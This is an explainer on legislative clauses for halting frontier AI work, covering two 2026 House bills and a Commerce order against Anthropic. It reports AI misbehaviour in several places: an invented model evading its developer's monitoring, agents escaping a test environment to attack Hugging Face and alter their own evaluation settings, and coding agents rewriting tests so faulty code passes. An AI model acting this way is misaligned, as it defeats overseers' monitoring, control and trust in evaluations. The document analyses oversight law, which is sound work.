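# Trigger, duration and termination clauses for a dormant AI halt statute

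## What a dormant halt statute is and which clauses it needs

A dormant halt statute is a law that a legislature passes in advance to let a government stop work on the most capable artificial intelligence systems, but only after a named official certifies that a condition written into the law exists. American law already contains similar powers for other emergencies. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* distinguishes powers that a President can use at any time from standby powers, which "remain dormant until the President formally declares a national emergency."

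A dormant halt statute lets AI work continue until somebody certifies a reason to stop it. Congress has not passed one, but two House bills from July 2026, the *FRONTIER Act* and the *AI Kill Switch Act*, would create something close. They came a month after the federal government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two of its models. A moratorium such as the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would instead keep a stop in place until Congress enacts legislation that protects the public from AI.

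### What a halt would stop

The FRONTIER Act sets its threshold for a frontier model at more than 10²⁶ computing operations in training, including later rounds of refinement. A company trains such a model by running huge quantities of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights. It also uses the model internally, for instance to write code or run experiments for the next model, and deploys it by offering it to outsiders.

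A halt order, the official act that uses the statute, can cover any of these stages, and the choice matters because a model can do damage before anyone releases it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that one of the models was a research prototype OpenAI never intended to release, so a ban on deployment alone would not have covered it. A ban on training alone would miss models that have already been trained. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) note in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that once dangerous systems exist, governments have to concentrate on inference, the running of a finished model.

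The FRONTIER Act is the broader of the two bills. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict all or part of a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a model. Unless the Secretary provided otherwise, the order would also cover modified versions and later models trained in substantial part on the halted model's outputs. It is not entirely clear whether an order could halt a first training run already under way, because the bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" above the threshold and is already available or in use in commerce. The AI Kill Switch Act lists stopping inference, cutting off users and shutting the system down, but not halting training. It covers only companies that offer their technology to third parties, so a model that its developer uses only internally would seem to fall outside it.

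Both bills deal with one company at a time. An order under the FRONTIER Act must name the developer and the models, so halting the whole industry would require a separate order, with its own grounds, for each firm.

### Why pass the power before deciding to use it

The plainest reason to enact a halt power in advance is speed. An official who already holds the power can use it within days, while a Congress that starts drafting after the danger appears may need months and may fail. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as elusive in September 2026, with President Trump still opposed to regulation. Existing laws are a poor substitute. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) reviewed eleven groups of existing authorities and concluded that they could not support a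 full system for tracking and licensing frontier AI. The closest to an off switch was section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934, which lets the government seize or shut down electronic devices, possibly including servers, in a national emergency, but they thought its use for AI unlikely.

By legislating early, lawmakers can also debate the statute before anyone knows which company the first order will affect or which President will be in office. They can settle who decides on a halt, what proof is required and how long the halt lasts without bargaining over a particular firm's product. But they must define a danger they have not seen, in a field where a computing threshold can go out of date quickly.

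The third reason is that international plans to slow or halt AI development need domestic law to carry them out. Because AI companies compete, no single lab can risk slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown. Society may need "the option to buy time", according to the statement, which thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards advanced AI as an extinction risk, goes further in the *Summary* (2026) of its governance research, which recommends building the ability to restrict AI development and then,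 probably, using it for a long halt. A government that promises other countries a halt must be able to order one at home, because companies own the models and run many of the data centers.

People with very different aims can therefore support the same statute. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many of the signers he had spoken to wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself. His colleague Mark Beall defended the AI Kill Switch Act in a press release from Rep. Lieu's office, arguing that cars can go fast because they have brakes. The obvious objection is that an existing power is easier to use, including for bad reasons, than one Congress must first create. Barnett and colleagues concede that halting measures would significantly expand government authority, but they reply that regulating dangerous AI after its release would take far more invasive measures,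 if it worked at all. That reply strongly supports early physical preparation, such as tracking chips, which gets harder with delay. It gives less support to creating the legal power early, since Congress could in principle do that later and the main benefit of doing it now is that the government could act faster when needed.

### Two clocks

Two time limits govern a dormant halt statute, and public discussion easily runs them together.

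One duration clause applies to the halt order and sets how long a company must stay stopped before the order ends or an official extends it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order, which is a short first order issued on preliminary grounds, lasts at most 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days unless the Secretary renews it.

The statute itself can also expire. A sunset clause ends the power on a set date unless Congress re-enacts it, whether or not anyone has ever issued an order. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets Presidents direct parts of industry for national defense, has such a clause. Bullock and colleagues recount that Congress re-enacted the Act in 2019 for a term ending in September 2025, and has let four of its original seven titles lapse.

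A law can limit how long each order lasts without setting an end date for the power to issue orders, or the reverse. The FRONTIER Act would authorize 90-day orders but has no sunset clause, so the power to issue them would be permanent. The AI Kill Switch Act sets no maximum length for a shutdown and no date on which the Secretary of Homeland Security would lose the authority to order one.

### The clauses in order

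To see how the parts fit together, suppose Congress has passed a statute with the FRONTIER Act's time limits and a sunset date of December 31, 2030. Suppose also that a company called Halden has a model, Tern, that only its staff use.

In late February 2030 an outside auditor discovers that Tern has been evading Halden's monitoring while it works on live computer networks. The statute's *trigger* is the condition that must exist before anyone may order a halt, here an imminent risk of catastrophe. The auditor's discovery does not satisfy the trigger by itself. A person or body with legal authority, called the *certifier*, must decide that the facts meet that condition. Here the certifier is the Secretary of Commerce. The auditor must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours and has no vote on the outcome.

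The next requirement is *evidence*. The Secretary has little more than the auditor's report, but that is enough for a preliminary determination. On March 4 the Secretary serves Halden a provisional order to stop using Tern on a set timetable. The order expires after 45 days, on April 18. To keep Tern idle after that, the Secretary needs a *finding*, a written determination that the trigger is met, with the facts and the main reasons. Halden does not ask for a hearing. The Secretary's staff spend five weeks testing the model, and on April 10 the Secretary signs the finding and issues a final order.

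The *duration* clause ends the order on July 9, after 90 days. *Renewal* extends an order for a further period. The bill requires a new finding based on the facts at the time, so the Secretary cannot renew the order by re-signing the April papers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office calls this a "fresh finding." Tern is still evading its monitors in July, so the Secretary makes that finding and the order continues into early October.

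The halt can now end in two ways. In the first, Halden rebuilds its monitoring in August, shows that it works and applies for *rescission*, the early ending of an order by the official who issued it. The Secretary must answer within 14 days, and must agree if Halden has met the criteria set out in the order. In the second, Halden fixes nothing, the Secretary's office misses the October date, and the order ends by *lapse*, which requires no decision by anyone. Tern would then be free to run again in the same condition as in February.

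If another company's model starts to misbehave in January 2031 and Congress has not re-enacted the statute, the sunset clause prevents the Secretary from issuing an order, however strong the evidence.

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, if it covered Tern at all, Halden would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary of Homeland Security to reconsider the order and 60 days to go to court. If both attempts failed, nothing in the bill's text would end the order.

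### What Congress hands over and how it can take it back

Congress plays little part in Halden's case because it has delegated the decision, which means it has passed a law that lets an official make binding choices within stated limits. The Secretary's order binds Halden without a further vote, and Congress learns of it from the copy that the Secretary must send to its committees within three days.

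The delegation itself has to go through the full lawmaking process. A member of the House or the Senate introduces a bill, which goes to one or more committees, and most bills go no further. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), a tracking page for the FRONTIER Act, records its introduction on July 23, 2026 and its referral the same day to the House committees on energy and commerce and on science. If a bill leaves committee, both houses must pass the same text, a requirement called bicameralism. Congress then presents the bill to the President, who can sign it into law or veto it. Congress can override a veto by a two-thirds vote of the members voting in each house.

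Congress also acts through joint and concurrent resolutions. A joint resolution passes both houses and goes to the President, and once signed, or passed over a veto, it has the same force as any other law. A concurrent resolution also passes both houses but never goes to the President. It can state an opinion or arrange Congress's own business, but it cannot change anyone's legal rights. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026) explains that since the Supreme Court's 1983 ruling in that case, Congress cannot cancel an official's use of delegated power by a vote that bypasses the President.

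Congress can grant a power more easily than it can take it back. With every seat filled and every member voting, 218 representatives and 51 senators can pass a halt statute that the President is willing to sign, though Senate rules on ending debate often raise the practical number of senators to 60. If Congress later wants to end a halt that the President supports, it needs 290 representatives and 67 senators to override a veto. With an expiry date, the side that wants the halt or the power to continue has to act instead. Presidents once had a general authority to reorganize federal agencies, which Congress renewed over several decades. The Congressional Research Service notes that this authority lapsed in 1984.

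### Two opposite failures

A halt statute can fail because the halt never starts, or because it ends too soon. The certifier might wait for proof that only the disaster itself would provide, or a deadline might pass during a change of administration, allowing a dangerous model to be used again. The statute can also fail because officials misuse the halt or never lift it. A Secretary might rely on findings that nobody outside the department can test to stop a company that has annoyed the White House, or to renew an order every 90 days out of habit.

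Guarding against unjustified halts usually makes it harder to order or maintain a justified one, and vice versa. The AI Kill Switch Act lets the Secretary act only after determining that a listed incident has occurred, which makes a pretext harder to invent but rules out a halt based on a forecast. The FRONTIER Act allows a halt based on a forecast, which requires more trust in whoever makes the forecast. Requiring several officials to agree would restrain a vindictive one, but it would also let any one of them block a halt that the country needs. Short orders limit the harm from a mistaken halt, but they also create more chances for a justified one to lapse through neglect.

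How a drafter should weigh the two failures depends partly on which mistakes can be undone. A needless three-month halt loses a company money and perhaps its lead over a rival, but rescinding the order stops the loss from growing, whereas a catastrophe can't be reversed. This favors making an order easy to trigger, at least for a first order of a few weeks. It is a much weaker reason to allow an order without an end date, because by the second or third renewal the government has had months to gather evidence, and a President who has come to like the power can veto a bill that would take it away.

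## The June 2026 order against Anthropic and the two bills that followed

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter to Anthropic, and the same day the company switched off its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every customer worldwide. Most customers got them back two and a half weeks later. Commerce used export-control law, which Congress did not write to halt AI, so the halt had no AI-specific trigger, no public finding and no announced end date.

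### The letter and its legal basis

Commerce acted through an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a license for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) describes such letters as a fairly regular tool for controlling sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often as a first step toward public rules. They normally concern specific buyers, but the letter to Anthropic required a license before any foreign person could access either model, including those living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees.

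Anthropic said it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time," according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), so it shut out everyone. This turned a rule about foreigners into a worldwide halt on deployment. Development could continue, since nothing in the reported terms stopped American staff from working with the models or training new ones.

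Commerce published neither the letter nor its reasons, so outside lawyers at first had to guess at the legal basis. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's late-June analysis, identifies two grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that authorizes interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets Commerce require a license when an item might reach the military-intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

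Commerce was stretching both. It had never treated an AI model, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that using software remotely through the cloud was not an export. A bill pending in Congress would grant it power over remote access, which implies that it did not already have that power. The military-intelligence rule also names particular countries, while the letter covered foreigners from every country. As Mayer Brown notes, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada quickly sued to overturn the letter, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

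### The government's reasons and the critics' reading

The administration said it feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, meaning get around their safeguards against misuse. According to Anthropic, the government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and could make the model find software vulnerabilities and show how to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too.

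In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's export-control bureau, defended the letter before the House Foreign Affairs Committee. S&P Global (2026) reported that he would not confirm whether Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk. He said another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was responsible for such evaluations. He also confirmed that there had been no interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export license applications, but an is-informed letter does not need their sign-off.

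Democratic Rep. Pramila Jayapal told Kessler the episode looked like ad hoc enforcement. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of open rules that apply to all. Some observers suspected a grudge. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare.

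The public evidence does not settle whether the government acted in good faith. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, though not for a rule covering every foreigner. Critics suspect a grudge because of the timing and because no other developer is known to have received such a letter. But another developer limited its new release in late June at the government's request, so Anthropic was not the only company under pressure. A written finding would have given critics and courts something specific to test, though it would not have proved good faith.

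### How the halt ended

Commerce eased the halt in stages. On June 26 a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that this let Anthropic supply the model to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On June 30 Commerce withdrew the restrictions, and by July 1 Fable 5 was back in general use. S&P Global calls this a partial reversal, but Bove says both models are available again to their previous users.

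Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. Anthropic announced that it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks and a shared plan for responding to them. It also promised to give federal authorities its frontier models to test before release, which goes well beyond repairing one flaw in Fable 5. The company made that promise while the government controlled access to its main products. If the letter had stated what Anthropic must fix, Commerce would have had less room to bargain for anything else.

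In its June 12 blog post, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided that it did so under a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts." Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the administration's voluntary testing scheme, so another letter remains possible without a new statute.

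### Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act

Members of the House introduced two bills on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, among the cosponsors. Most of the bill deals with transparency, audits and incident reports, and section 8 contains the halt power.

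The process under the FRONTIER Act starts when the Secretary of Commerce makes a preliminary determination that a company's development, deployment or internal use of a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The term covers present or impending dangers of mass casualties or at least a billion dollars in damage. The Secretary must consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security but does not need that official's agreement, and no technical assessment is required at this stage.

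Before issuing a provisional order, the Secretary must normally notify the company and give it a chance to respond and fix the problem. The bill sets no minimum time for these steps. If the danger is too imminent to wait, the Secretary can skip them by explaining why in writing, but must then promptly give the company a chance to fix the problem after serving the order.

The order takes effect as soon as the company receives it. It must name the models, describe the conduct that creates the risk, set a timetable for compliance and state the criteria for rescission. It must also describe any corrective action the company could take to remove the risk, so Anthropic would have known from the first day what it had to do.

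The company then has ten days to apply for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from receiving the application to hold one and decide. A hearing officer chosen by the Secretary can preside. The company is entitled to see all the information behind the order, and the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports it.

A final order is allowed only if the provisional order is still in effect, the Secretary has made the full written finding, and either the company has let the ten days pass or the Secretary has decided its application. If Commerce has already published methods for assessing the risk, the finding must include a technical assessment that applies them. The Secretary can renew the 90-day final order any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, by making a new finding before the current period runs out.

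The Secretary can rescind an order at any point, including during the provisional stage. The Secretary must lift all or part of an order once doing so would no longer create an imminent catastrophic risk, even if the company has not met the stated criteria. If the Secretary refuses a company's application, the Secretary can summarily reject a repeat application that lacks substantially new facts.

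Except on constitutional claims, no court can review a provisional order until the Secretary has issued a final one. The company can then sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which must set a schedule within ten days, but the order stays in force unless the court suspends it. The June halt lasted less than three weeks, so under section 8 it could have begun and ended as a provisional order without any court reviewing whether Commerce had met the statute's conditions.

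The Secretary must send each order and renewal to four congressional committees within three days, notify them within seven days of an order ending, and report to them at least twice a year. The public would learn less than Congress, because the publication duty covers final orders, renewals and rescissions but not provisional orders. A provisional halt on the scale of June's could therefore stay officially unpublished until Commerce lifted it.

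Section 8 would also be the only way for the federal government to stop a developer on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This restriction would bind the President as well as the agencies, and a company could sue over an order that bypassed it. It might not have prevented the June letter, because it would apply only when that risk is a substantial part of the government's reason for acting. Commerce had cited diversion to foreign military intelligence, so a court would have to decide whether that was the real reason.

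The civil penalty for disobeying an order is up to $10 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. Anyone who willfully violates an order, or directs someone else to, faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, up to ten years in prison, or both.

### The calendar, with dates

In another version of the example about Halden, the invented company whose model Tern evaded its monitoring, the Secretary still serves the provisional order on March 4, 2030, but this time Halden asks for a hearing, on the last permitted day. Each official step then takes as long as the FRONTIER Act allows.

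| Day | Date in 2030 | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | March 4 | The Secretary issues and serves the provisional order, which takes effect |
| 3 | March 7 | Deadline for sending the order to Congress |
| 10 | March 14 | Halden applies for a hearing on the last permitted day |
| 40 | April 13 | Deadline for the Secretary to hold the hearing and decide |
| 45 | April 18 | The provisional order lapses, and the Secretary issues the final order |
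| 135 | July 17 | The final order lapses unless the Secretary has renewed it |
| 225 | October 15 | A first renewal of the full 90 days ends |

Waiting until April 18 to issue the final order is risky. The Secretary can issue one only while a provisional order is in effect, and the provisional order lapses "upon the date" that falls 45 days after service. If that means the start of the day, a final order signed on the afternoon of April 18 would be too late. A careful Secretary would sign by April 17, and the 90 days would then end on July 16.

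A quick hearing brings the handover forward, because the provisional order lapses seven days after the Secretary's decision if that comes before day 45. If Halden applies early and the Secretary rules against it on March 25, the provisional order ends on April 1, which leaves a week to complete the finding and sign the final order. Commerce would be wise to have the finding nearly ready before it announces the hearing's result.

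### If the Secretary misses the hearing deadline

If April 13 passes without a decision, neither side wins by default under the bill. Tern stays idle because the provisional order has five days left. But because Halden applied for a hearing, the Secretary must decide that application before issuing a final order.

A decision on April 16 would be late but would still leave time to sign the final order. If there is no decision by April 18, the provisional order lapses and Halden can switch Tern back on. A final order is then impossible, because there is no provisional order for it to follow. Section 8 also bars the Secretary from issuing a second provisional order against substantially the same activity unless it rests on materially different facts. Under the exclusivity clause, no federal official could use another law to stop Tern on the ground of the same imminent catastrophe.

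So a slow hearing could leave the government without power over a dangerous model until something new happened. A company has some reason to file on the tenth day, which leaves only five days between the deadline for a decision and the end of the provisional order, compared with 14 if it files on the first day.

The ban on repeat orders is sound, because without it a Secretary could issue one 45-day order after another and never make a finding or face a judge. The gap is narrow enough to close without removing the ban. If the law counted silence as a refusal, the Secretary could issue the final order on time but would have little reason to hold a real hearing. A better fix would extend the provisional order once, by perhaps ten days, when the decision is late. The developer would lose no more than those ten days, and the Secretary would have to explain the delay to Congress.

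### The AI Kill Switch Act

Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the other bill, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), with Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The bill would make covered companies maintain the technical ability to shut their systems down, which section 8 of the FRONTIER Act does not require. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency, order companies to use that ability.

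The power becomes available after a "covered incident", which must happen outside structured testing. The bill lists four kinds:

- An AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Its unintended conduct kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
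- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

A company must report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The Secretary then consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, determines whether a covered incident has occurred, and can order the company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. That could mean cutting off one account or shutting down the whole system. The company must preserve the model's weights and operating data, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The department must then check that it has done so, for instance by inspecting the site. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act has no equivalent inspection duty.

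The bill applies only to companies that offer a covered system to outsiders and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, so suppose Halden sells access to Tern on that scale. If the department served the order at noon on March 4, the company would have until noon on March 6 to petition for reconsideration. Tern would stay off in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to reply, until March 11, and silence would count as refusal. Halden would also have until May 3, 60 days after the order, to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it. Waiting for the Secretary's reply would use up a week of that time.

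The bill sets no deadlines after May 3 and has no expiry, renewal or rescission criteria. Halden might argue that a shutdown becomes disproportionate once it has repaired the fault, but the bill ties proportionality to the incident rather than to the remaining danger. Tern could therefore be switched back on after 45 days if Commerce missed its deadline under one bill, but would stay off indefinitely if Homeland Security missed its deadline under the other.

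None of the shutdown actions the bill names expressly covers training. Because an order "may include" those actions, the Secretary could argue that the list is only illustrative and that a proportionate response can extend to a training run. That argument is weak, because the bill ties the power to an incident that has already happened and never mentions stopping the training of a new model.

It is also not entirely clear how the bill treats internal models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the covered systems as those that companies offer to third parties, but the bill defines covered technology only by whether the computing used to develop it cost more than $100 million. A company that qualifies by selling one model might therefore have to obey an order about another that it uses only internally. Halden as first described, with one model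 that only its staff use, would fall outside the bill on either reading.

Civil penalties run to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order and $2 million a day for other violations, and there are no criminal penalties. If Congress passed both bills unchanged, they could conflict. Any Homeland Security order that rested substantially on an imminent catastrophic risk would be unenforceable under the FRONTIER Act, because the Kill Switch Act does not expressly refer to section 8. Congress could fix this by adding one sentence.

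### What a general halt would have to add

Both bills act on named developers. Halting five companies under the FRONTIER Act would therefore take five provisional orders, up to five hearings within the same 40 days, and five findings, each about that company's own models. One company might win its hearing and continue while its rivals were halted. The clause on models trained from the halted one helps only a little, because the order binds only the named developer, its affiliates and successors, and people knowingly acting in concert with them. A competitor that had independently copied the model's abilities could continue.

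A general halt statute would need a trigger that applies to a class of systems, such as evidence that models above a certain capability level can escape their developers' control. The halt order would have to define its targets by category, for instance every training run above a set amount of computing, and take effect on publication, because officials cannot serve papers on a developer they do not know about. It would have to cover first training runs explicitly. It would also need a way for an individual company to show that its work does not pose the danger, and exemptions for services that hospitals or power grids cannot quickly replace.

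Finding training runs is harder than defining them. A government can check whether a named company has switched off a public service, but to know that nobody is training a large model, it would need reports from data centers or cloud providers and inspectors to verify them. Neither halt power includes a reporting and inspection system, and without one a general order would mostly restrain the companies willing to obey it.

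The European Union has a power that overlaps with a halt. Article 93 of its AI Act, which has applied since August 2026, lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict a general-purpose model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But this power, too, works provider by provider, and the article sets no fixed duration and does not mention training. Britain appears to have no comparable power in force, although its government announced in July 2024 that it would seek legislation on the most powerful models. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets British ministers make general emergency regulations, which lapse after 30 days, but Parliament did not write the Act for AI.

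### Where the bills stand in December 2026

Neither American bill is close to becoming law. In late November the Kill Switch Act was still with the House Homeland Security Committee, and the FRONTIER Act remained as introduced. In August Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, pushed for a September markup, the session at which a committee amends and votes on a bill, for the FRONTIER Act. He also wanted to add language on containing AI systems in response to the Hugging Face attack (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

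In mid-September ten members, including Obernolte, Trahan and Lieu, asked House leaders for urgent action on AI. In their letter, they called the recent incidents "warning shots" (U.S. Representative Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). A day later, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor.

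The main dispute over the FRONTIER Act is about state law more than the halt power. As introduced, the bill would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Lieu has said he would reject a bill that makes federal standards a ceiling. On November 19 Trahan published an outline that would keep state laws with stronger protections and displace only weaker ones, but no bill text had followed by the end of the month, Broadband Breakfast reported. The dispute could delay section 8 even if most members like it, because the state-law provisions are in the same bill.

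Lieu wants Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act in the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress. This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then expires. The sponsors would then have to reintroduce their bills, with new numbers and committee referrals. Lieu would be in a stronger position by then, because House Democrats, who take control of the chamber in January, have elected him caucus chair.

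## Defining the condition that activates a halt

If the sponsors have to reintroduce their bills in January, they can also reconsider the trigger. The FRONTIER Act relies on a forecast of catastrophe and the AI Kill Switch Act relies on an incident that has already happened, but drafters have other choices. The table applies six kinds of trigger to Tern, the invented model that an auditor caught evading its developer's monitoring in February 2030.

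| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | Would it apply to Tern? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that has happened | Disasters, with little room for a pretext | The first disaster, and every near miss | No, because Tern has hurt nobody |
| Imminent risk | Dangers that officials notice in time | Dangers that officials fail to foresee or prefer to ignore | Yes, if the Secretary thinks the evasion could lead to catastrophe |
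| Measured capability | Powerful models, before they misbehave | Abilities that tests fail to reveal | Only if Tern scores high enough, whether or not it evades monitoring |
| Computing threshold | Every large training run | Small, efficient models | Yes, from the day its training passed the threshold |
| Event abroad or under an agreement | Foreign halts that the United States has promised to match | Dangers at home while nothing changes abroad | No |
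| Open-ended discretion | Whatever worries the official | Nothing in principle, but it offers no protection against misuse | Yes, if the official wishes |

One law could include both a harm trigger and an imminent-risk trigger. The risk trigger would allow action before harm occurs, and the harm trigger would make it harder for a reluctant official to keep waiting after an incident.

A computing threshold works badly as the only trigger. Leading companies routinely exceed any plausible threshold, so the law would amount to a moratorium. Both bills instead use computing to decide which models they cover. The FRONTIER Act counts operations, while the AI Kill Switch Act covers systems whose computing would cost more than $100 million at the "prevailing market price" of cloud services. Under a literal reading, if cloud prices halved, a model that took $150 million of computing would no longer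 be covered, even though it was no safer.

A trigger tied to foreign conduct addresses the worry that an American halt would let a rival take the lead. Congress could authorize a halt on training above a certain size that takes effect once the President certifies that China has imposed the same limit on its own companies. American negotiators could then promise a halt that needed no further vote in Congress. This trigger would do nothing about a dangerous American model during the talks, so the statute should also include a domestic trigger.

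### The two bills side by side

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| When the power arises | Before harm, on a "foreseeable and material risk" | After a covered incident |
| Deaths and injuries | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | At least 10 deaths |
| Money | More than $1 billion in damage to property, not counting falls in share prices | At least $100 million in economic damage |
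| Misbehavior without harm | Matters only as evidence of a catastrophic risk | Concealment, interference with a shutdown or loss of control is enough |
| Behavior during tests | Counts | Does not count |
| What officials can change by rule | Coverage thresholds, but only upward | Definitions of covered companies and technology, every year |

The lower numbers make the Kill Switch Act look easier to trigger, but they apply only to harm that has already occurred. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce can act on a prediction, provided that the predicted harm would come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

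- It gives someone help, not publicly available, in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Under the single-incident rule, a thousand unconnected thefts of $2 million each would not reach the threshold, even though they would cost $2 billion in total. The bill also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government, so the military's lawful use of a model would not be grounds for the Secretary to halt it.

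The definition of an "imminent catastrophic risk" as a "present or impending catastrophic risk" is loose. Because "present" describes the risk rather than the harm, a literal reading covers a risk that exists today even if the disaster is years away. A court might infer more urgency from the word "imminent" and the label "emergency order." Drafters who want to limit the power to near-term danger should require that the *harm* be likely within a stated period, such as six months. Those who also want to cover slower dangers should drop the word "imminent."

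The Kill Switch Act is too broad in a different way. Its clause on unintended goals would cover a coding agent that rewrites a test so that its faulty program appears to pass. Agents do this often enough that the Secretary of Homeland Security could probably find a covered incident at any large developer. The Secretary's power would then be limited only by the requirement that the response be proportionate. The FRONTIER Act's rules on incident reports are a better template, because they count a model's deception of its developer only if it demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk."

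Neither bill treats capability alone as a trigger. A model that could do most of the work of an AI company's research staff might improve its successors faster than anyone could check them, but to justify an order, the Secretary of Commerce would have to connect that ability to a weapon, an autonomous crime or an escape from control.

### The Hugging Face break-in under each bill

The July break-in at Hugging Face happened during a cybersecurity evaluation of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

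This would not be a covered incident under the Kill Switch Act, because the bill excludes anything that happens within "red-teaming or other structured testing," and the agents were taking a test. Without that exclusion it would be covered, since nobody at OpenAI intended the agents to attack another company.

The government would reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that Hugging Face's live systems were not part of one. But the bill describes red-teaming as only one kind of structured testing, which implies that other kinds can take place outside a controlled environment, and it does not define structured testing at all. The government's better argument is that the break-in happened to a company that was not part of any test. A court might well accept that, but OpenAI would have a respectable case.

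The drafters probably did not foresee the problem, since the text is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the break-in. They had good reason for the exclusion, because a company will test less if bad behavior in a test can trigger a shutdown. But a new model is also likely to misbehave first during a test.

The exclusion should therefore cover only what the developer authorized for the test. Congress could provide that an event falls outside structured testing once the system affects any computer, account or person that the developer had not cleared for the test, even if the developer owns the computer. *AI #195* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes an OpenAI account of a July 19 incident in which five agents ran commands on OpenAI's research computers and changed evaluation settings. No outside company was involved, but agents that can alter their own evaluation are at least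 as worrying as agents that can break into someone else's servers.

The FRONTIER Act's halt power has no exclusion for testing, so it would not matter that the incident happened during an evaluation. The agents carried out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, and they evaded their developer's control. The Secretary would still have to show the scale of the danger. Public accounts describe an intrusion, not mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage, so the case for an order would rest on what the same models might do next. Hundreds of agents joining an attack on a real company seems enough for a preliminary determination. For a final order, the Secretary would need evidence that the models could cause much greater harm and that OpenAI's repairs had not removed the risk.

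### Why capability triggers age

A capability trigger could have given the government power over such models before the break-in, but it is hard to choose a capability level that will still be meaningful when the law takes effect.

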